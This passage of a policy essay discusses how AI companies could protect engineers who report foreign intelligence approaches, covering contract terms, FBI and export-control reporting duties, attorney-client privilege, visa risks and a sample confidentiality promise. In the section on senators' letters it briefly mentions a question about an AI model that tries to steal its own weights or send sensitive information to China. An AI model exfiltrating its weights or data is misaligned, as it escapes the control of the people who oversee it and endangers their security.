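A company could start by putting the promise in each employee's signed contract, next to the at-will clause. This would largely remove the difficulty in *Guz*, because the employee would no longer be relying on an implied understanding that contradicts a signed term. The clause should list the conduct it forgives, such as undeclared contact or a paid call about published work. It should also require the employee's consent to any change, so that the company cannot withdraw the promise as Pacific Bell did. The company could still dismiss a reporter and give another reason, so the clause should require the company to prove that reason.

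A guaranteed payment would make breaking the promise expensive. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year, has $1.2 million in unvested shares and would need six months to find another job. Dismissal would cost her about $1.4 million. The contract could require the company to pay her six months' salary and let all her shares vest if it dismisses her within two years of a report, unless it proves an unrelated reason. In the reporting model, this reduces both her loss if the company breaks its promise and the chance that it will. OpenAI's exit agreements are a good reason to put these terms in the share grant and to give her the same right to sell shares as current staff.

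Someone who expects to lose their job could abuse this protection by reporting a harmless LinkedIn message. The company could exclude from it layoffs that affect a whole team and performance reviews that began before the report. Money is also a poor substitute for a visa, so a foreign engineer might prefer a guaranteed period of paid employment in which to find a new sponsor.

In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some AI companies listed an external third party among those who can receive staff concerns. A company could have that third party receive reports of foreign approaches too, much as NASA receives pilots' reports on behalf of their regulator. The third party would need staff who understand intelligence services, and a contract that the company cannot cancel because it dislikes the advice given to employees.

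The recipient should also have its own lawyers because, as AIWI points out, a company's lawyers have to act in the company's interest. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous, since most employees probably report internally first.

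Outside review would help most with disguised penalties. A retired judge or an experienced arbitrator could examine any dismissal, demotion or lengthy access change that followed a report. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy describes no appeal and does not promise that the company won't use legal privilege to withhold its internal discussions. A reviewer who cannot read those discussions would struggle to learn why the company acted, so the contract should require the company to share them in confidence.

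Finally, a company could publish what happened to people who reported. It might count the foreign approaches reported, changes to reporters' access, restrictions lifted within 90 days, and reporters who left within two years. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal posted on an online forum, said that no major AI company published outcome data on its reporting system. SB 53 already requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of staff disclosures and the company's responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Those summaries would include few reports of foreign approaches, but a company could keep similar records of such reports.

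Having few reports would limit what the counts could prove. If 20 people report and none loses their job, the true chance of dismissal could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is barely below the 15 per cent at which the employee in the earlier example would stay silent. With 100 reports and no dismissals, the upper limit falls to about 3 per cent. A company with three reports a year should also avoid publishing details that could identify someone. Several companies could solve both problems by combining their figures.

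### The case for keeping discretion

A security chief could fairly object that these promises require a company to commit before it knows the facts. An engineer who reports one paid call may have made ten, or a recruiter may have coached her. If the company has to justify every restriction to an outsider, it may act too slowly, and explaining its reasons could reveal how it detected her. Companies that work for the government can also promise less, because they cannot restore a clearance that officials have withdrawn.

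According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. The risk is real if employees can take documents to anyone they like. It is much smaller if reports go to a vetted recipient, and an engineer can describe a recruiter's questions without handing over any code.

The other objections are strongest for decisions about access. No sensible company would let an arbitrator order it to show model weights to someone it distrusts. But the company can keep control of access and let the reviewer decide what it owes the employee. The reviewer could order it to continue her pay and vesting, correct her file or compensate her, but not to restore her access. The company could still restrict access within minutes in a real emergency, and it would bear the cost if it had been too cautious.

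The promise also needs exclusions, because no company should have to keep employing someone who sold its model weights. It could exclude people who knowingly passed on highly sensitive material for money, or who lied in their report. The company should have to prove either charge to the reviewer. Otherwise it could escape its promise by claiming that a report was incomplete, as General Ellis's command did with Cooke.

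Employers will probably find the guaranteed payment hardest to accept, because a jury or reviewer might get a case wrong. A company could begin with a smaller guarantee, perhaps six months' salary and a year's vesting, and raise it if few people abuse it. Even that would be worth more to a frightened engineer than a handbook promise that the company can withdraw. The contract should also warn her, before she gives any details, that the company may have to pass some of them to the authorities.

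## What an AI company tells the government

An American AI company with no classified contracts can usually keep an employee's report of a foreign approach private, but a company with classified contracts often has to tell the FBI. Prosecutors can demand the report from either one, so neither can truthfully promise an employee complete secrecy.

### No general duty to report a crime

People and companies in the United States that learn of a crime generally have no duty to tell the police. A federal offence called *misprision of felony* carries up to three years in prison for someone who knows of a federal felony, conceals it and does not report it as soon as possible. Courts have long held that the person must do something to hide the crime, and that silence alone is not enough.

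In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstruction and misprision (concealing a felony) for covering up a data breach. Hackers had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers in 2016, while federal regulators were already investigating Uber's security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 as though they had earned a reward for finding a flaw, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He received three years' probation and later lost his appeal.

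A company does not actively conceal a crime by writing down an engineer's account of a recruiter's call and telling nobody outside the company. It would be at legal risk if it deleted the recruiter's messages or told FBI agents that there had been no call. If officials abroad have only visited an engineer's parents, there may be no federal felony to conceal.

The company is also largely free to tell the FBI. California's privacy law, for instance, lets businesses cooperate with law enforcement over suspected crimes, though European data protection law requires a company to justify passing on such details about its staff there. An American employee's main protection against voluntary disclosure is whatever the company has promised her, and a court might refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime. A promise to ask her before volunteering anything, except in an emergency, is easier to defend.

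### Companies with classified contracts

In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This work normally requires staff with security clearances, so the reporting rules for defence contractors probably apply to at least some of these companies.

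Those rules appear in *Reporting requirements*, part of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A contractor must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any information about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations, with a copy to the agency that oversees its clearance. The duty also covers unclassified information and employees without clearances. If a recruiter asks an engineer who works on a consumer chatbot for unreleased model weights, her employer may have to report it because colleagues in the same building do classified work. She could argue that a call to her home did not happen at a company location, but a security officer who is unsure has good reason to report it anyway, since the company could lose its clearance for breaking the rules.

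Contractors must also report suspicious contacts involving cleared employees, including any sign that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them, and *adverse information* about those employees. *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, Exum and McEllen's training slides for contractors, defines adverse information as anything that reflects badly on an employee's integrity or suggests that the person may be less able to protect secrets. A cleared engineer who admits to two paid calls with a recruiter has therefore probably given her employer both kinds of information to report. The self-reporting rules also cover people who are still applying for a clearance.

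The company still has to report if she resigns. It is not allowed to report rumour, but courts have held that an employee cannot sue a contractor for defamation over a report the rules require. The government may withhold the name of a source to whom it has expressly promised confidentiality, which helps a colleague who reports her more than it helps an engineer who reports herself.

The contractor keeps more control over discipline. It must have a "graduated scale" of penalties for security violations, but the rules do not set the severity of each step. A company could build its amnesty into this scale by giving the lowest penalty to people who come forward, although it must still tell the government what action it took.

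More AI researchers may soon come under these duties. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, might require clearances for AI work on cryptography. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The NSA denied slowing down technology, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Since ordinary US clearances are open only to citizens, a clearance requirement could exclude foreign researchers from the work.

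### Incident-reporting laws for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. None of these laws appears to require a report when a foreign state approaches an employee but no theft follows.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. A theft of weights that hurts nobody does not count as a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. Both laws concern what happens to a model or because of one, so neither requires a developer to report a threatening phone call to an engineer.

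The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. If an engineer's report of a threat leads her company to discover that somebody has copied the weights, the five days would begin, and the company would probably include her account in its report to regulators.

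| What the employee reports | Company without classified contracts | Cleared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's job offer, which she ignored | No duty | Must report if she has a clearance and the offer looks suspicious |
| A threat to relatives, with nothing given away | No duty | Must tell the FBI if it suggests possible espionage |
| Confidential information given under threat | Usually no duty | Must tell the FBI, and report adverse information if she has a clearance |
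| Stolen model weights | EU report likely, California report only after death or injury | The same, plus the FBI |

### When the government demands the report

A federal grand jury can subpoena a company's notes without showing *probable cause*, the level of suspicion a judge requires before issuing a search warrant. The company can ask a court to narrow an unreasonable demand, but its promise of confidentiality to an employee is no defence. Congressional committees and the parties to a private lawsuit can also issue subpoenas. A colleague who sues over his own dismissal might therefore obtain part of the employee's file, though a judge can restrict who reads it.

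The company can usually tell the employee about a grand jury subpoena, because federal secrecy rules do not bind recipients, but a court order can forbid it in some cases. The company can therefore promise to warn her where the law allows, which would give her lawyer time to object.

A company can also write down less. It needs to record that officials visited an engineer's parents, but it may not need the parents' names or address. It can set a date for deleting old reports, as long as it stops deleting when it learns of an investigation. Destroying records to obstruct a federal inquiry can bring up to twenty years in prison. Early deletion can also hurt the employee, who may need the record to prove that she reported promptly. If she keeps a dated receipt, as pilots do, she can still prove it even if the company deletes more of its records.

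### When disclosure pays the company

An employee who tells a foreign caller about controlled chip technology may have made an illegal export, even if she took the call at home. Her employer can also be liable, and can reduce its penalty by reporting the violation.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces most US export controls on commercial technology. In an especially serious case, its guidelines set the starting point for a fine at up to the legal maximum, or up to half the maximum if the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. The maximum is often twice the value of the transaction. If officials valued the leaked technology at $2 million, the starting point could be up to $4 million without disclosure and up to $2 million with it. The bureau also holds it against a company if the company deliberately decided not to disclose a significant violation.

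The Justice Department offers a similar bargain in criminal cases. It often declines to prosecute a company that comes forward, cooperates and fixes the problem. To get full credit, the company has to tell prosecutors what it knows about the individuals involved, and its best evidence may be the engineer's own confession. Universities faced the same incentive under the False Claims Act.

An employee can disclose her own export violation too, but she can lose the credit for it if the government has already learned of the violation from someone else and begun an inquiry. In the earlier comparison with cartels, a lone employee had no partner who could report first, but here her employer may do so. If she tells the company on Monday and its lawyers contact the bureau on Thursday, she could be too late by the time she finds her own lawyer.

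An employer that wants these reports could promise to give her lawyer several days' notice, so that she and the company can file together. It can also tell the government that she came forward and acted under threat. The company would keep its credit if it took both steps, provided the delay is short and nobody else reports the leak first. As with the universities, disclosure does not oblige the company to dismiss her.

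### Whom the company's lawyers represent

A report to the company's lawyers may be less confidential than an employee expects, because the lawyers owe their duty of confidentiality to the company. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, and its management can waive it without asking the employee.

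In 2001, AOL's lawyers interviewed three employees as part of an investigation into the company's dealings with another internet firm. The lawyers said that they represented the company but could also represent the employees if no conflict arose. When a grand jury later asked for the interview records, AOL agreed to hand them over. The three, by then former employees, objected that they had believed the lawyers represented them too. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, holding that an offer of future representation had not made them clients.

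Careful company lawyers now begin such interviews by explaining that they represent the company. The explanation keeps the company free to waive the privilege, and it gives the employee fair warning if she understands it. But a frightened engineer may hear only that the conversation is "privileged" and not realize that the company can waive that privilege.

Privilege covers what she said to the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors can still ask her whether she took the recruiter's money. To earn credit under Justice Department policy, a company must disclose the relevant facts but need not waive its privilege. It can therefore keep the lawyer's memo private and still tell prosecutors most of what she said.

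If the company pays for an independent lawyer for an employee, the attorney-client privilege belongs to the employee. The agreement should state that the lawyer does not have to tell the company anything and that the company cannot stop paying because it dislikes the advice.

### What two senators asked nine companies

On April 29, 2026, Senators Banks and Grassley sent letters that put pressure on AI companies to tell the government more. The recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The text published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks contains nine questions and a May 26 deadline for answers, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave the date as May 20.

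The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access to model weights or related assets, and how that number has changed. They also asked which roles, if any, are closed to Chinese nationals, and how the companies vet staff, detect insider threats and monitor people with sensitive access.

They asked what each company would tell the government if it suspected that someone linked to China or another foreign country had accessed or copied weights or other sensitive information. They asked any company without a policy to "state so and explain why". In a separate question, they asked about a model that tries to steal its own weights or send sensitive information to China.

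None of the nine questions covers what happens to an employee who reports pressure, although the letter describes Chinese intimidation of researchers abroad. The notification question, like the incident laws, applies only when someone has already accessed the information. A company could answer that question fully and still have no policy for an engineer who has refused a caller's demand.

The questions about nationality could also discourage reports. Suppose a company tells the Senate in May that nine Chinese nationals have access to its weights, and in August that eight do. If the ninth had lost access for a month after reporting a threat, a change made to protect her would be counted in a figure meant to show that the company had tightened security. Colleagues who knew about the count might wonder whether the company would use their reports to reduce it.

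None of the nine companies appears to have published a reply, though some may have answered privately. They had no legal duty to answer, since a senator's letter is not a subpoena. The senators asked what government help would be useful, so a company could have proposed a safe way for threatened employees to contact the authorities.

### What US agencies offer, and what Germany's does

In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies, including the NSA through its AI Security Center, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Under *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), the agencies may share intelligence about threats, test the companies' defences and help with "personnel vetting". On December 8 the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign services that target the labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA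 says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

Government help with vetting could be valuable to a company that cannot tell a real consultancy from a cover company. But the government can vet only people whose names it has, so a company that accepts this help may have to hand over staff details. An engineer who reported a threat last month could reasonably ask whether the company will give the government her name and her report.

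The companies also have many informal links to these agencies. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. These people know whom to call when an employee is in danger, but their presence may also make an employee doubt that what she tells the company will stay within it.

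Other parts of the government's effort are weaker. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that counterintelligence had fallen behind the threat to AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) also reports that the White House had not set up a dedicated framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the *New York Times* reported in December that the administration had disbanded the Justice and Commerce departments' joint strike force against technology theft.

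Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can share software flaws. It creates no similar channel for sharing recruiters' messages and imposes no duty to report when staff are approached. None of these measures publicly promises anything to the employee who was approached.

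An employee can call the FBI, whose agents investigate crimes as well as foreign spying. They may treat her purely as a victim, and American prosecutors have wide discretion not to bring charges. But what she says can become evidence, and lying to an agent is itself a crime. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, was convicted of lying to the FBI as well as of conspiring to pass secrets to China.

Germany separates intelligence work from policing. Its domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, has no power to arrest anyone. German police and prosecutors generally have to investigate once they have concrete grounds to suspect an offence, but the service does not. Its officers can listen to an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has approached, advise her on how to answer the next message, and take no further action. They can also advise her employer.

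The law still requires the service to pass on information about particularly serious crimes in some circumstances, so an engineer who has handed over a state secret should see a lawyer first. But the German arrangement lets someone who has only received a threat or taken one odd consulting call get official advice with much less risk of starting a criminal case. An American company could offer some of the same protection by paying for a lawyer to describe an employee's problem to the FBI without naming her and ask how agents would treat her.

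### A visit to an engineer's parents

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company has an H-1B visa, which ties her right to work to her employer. Her mother phones to say that two officials came to the house and asked which models her daughter works on. The engineer has told the officials nothing. Her company has no classified contracts, and she decides to report the visit.

| Step | Who learns what | Whether the company has a choice |
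|---|---|---|
| She tells the company's named contact | The contact learns of the visit | The company need not tell the government |
| The contact asks a company lawyer for advice | The lawyer learns the facts, and the company owns the privilege | The company can later waive it |
| The company blocks her access to one model for 30 days | Her manager learns of the restriction but not the reason | The company decides |
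| Her own lawyer contacts the FBI, with her consent | The FBI learns of the visit and perhaps her name | She decides, but cannot take the information back |
| A grand jury subpoenas the company's file | Prosecutors learn what the company wrote down | The company must comply or persuade a court to intervene |
| She travels abroad and applies for a new visa | Consular officers may see what other agencies have shared | Neither she nor the company controls this |

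At a cleared contractor, the engineer would not have an ordinary clearance because she is not a citizen, so the rules on contacts with cleared employees would mostly not cover her. But a security officer could well regard the officials' questions about her work as possible espionage, and the company might then have to write to the FBI before she had agreed to anything.

The visit does not make her deportable, but US officials can refuse a visa to someone they reasonably believe is coming to spy or break export laws, and the State Department has broad power to revoke visas. Courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal. An officer who reads that a foreign government is pressing her for information might see her as a victim or as a risk. The danger is probably greatest when she leaves the country and needs a new visa to return, so she should get advice before booking a flight to see her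 parents.

The access restriction could affect her immigration status too. An H-1B employer has to file an amended petition if the job changes materially. Blocking her access to one model for a month should not require that, but moving her from research to an unrelated job might. The petition would have to describe the new job but would not have to mention the visit to her parents. If the company dismissed her, it would have to notify the immigration authorities, and she would usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

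She should also be careful about which immigration lawyer she asks. The lawyer who filed her visa petition often represents both her and the company, and may be unable to keep what she says from her employer.

The government can also take away access that the company has promised to keep. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Under that order, a company could have kept a promise to continue paying a foreign engineer, but not a promise to preserve her access.

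"Your report will remain confidential" would therefore be untrue, even at a company that meant to protect her. A truthful version for a company without classified contracts might read:

> We will not tell the government about your report unless you agree, the law requires it, or we believe someone is in immediate danger. The only other exception is that if controlled technology has left the company, we may report that, and our report may identify you. We will give your lawyer five working days' notice first, unless the law or an emergency prevents it. If anyone demands your report through a legal process, we will tell you where the law allows and hand over only what we must. Inside the company, only the security contact and one lawyer will know what you told us, unless we need to tell someone else to protect you or our systems. Our lawyers represent the company, so we will pay for you to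 have your own lawyer before you give us any details. We cannot control what prosecutors or immigration officials decide.

A cleared contractor would have to replace the opening with something like "We must report possible espionage to the FBI, and may have to do so before asking you."

This wording will put some people off, because it mentions prosecutors and immigration officials to an employee who may have been thinking only about her mother. A shorter promise would probably bring in more reports at first. But an employee who discovers the exceptions after speaking can no longer choose whether to speak, and her colleagues may hear about it. The company can put fewer people off by publishing the terms to all staff before anyone needs them, and by letting employees ask anonymously how it would treat a hypothetical case.

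At a cleared contractor, even a hypothetical question could give the security officer enough information to trigger a report. An employee there would do better to ask an independent lawyer, who has no duty to report under the contractor rules.
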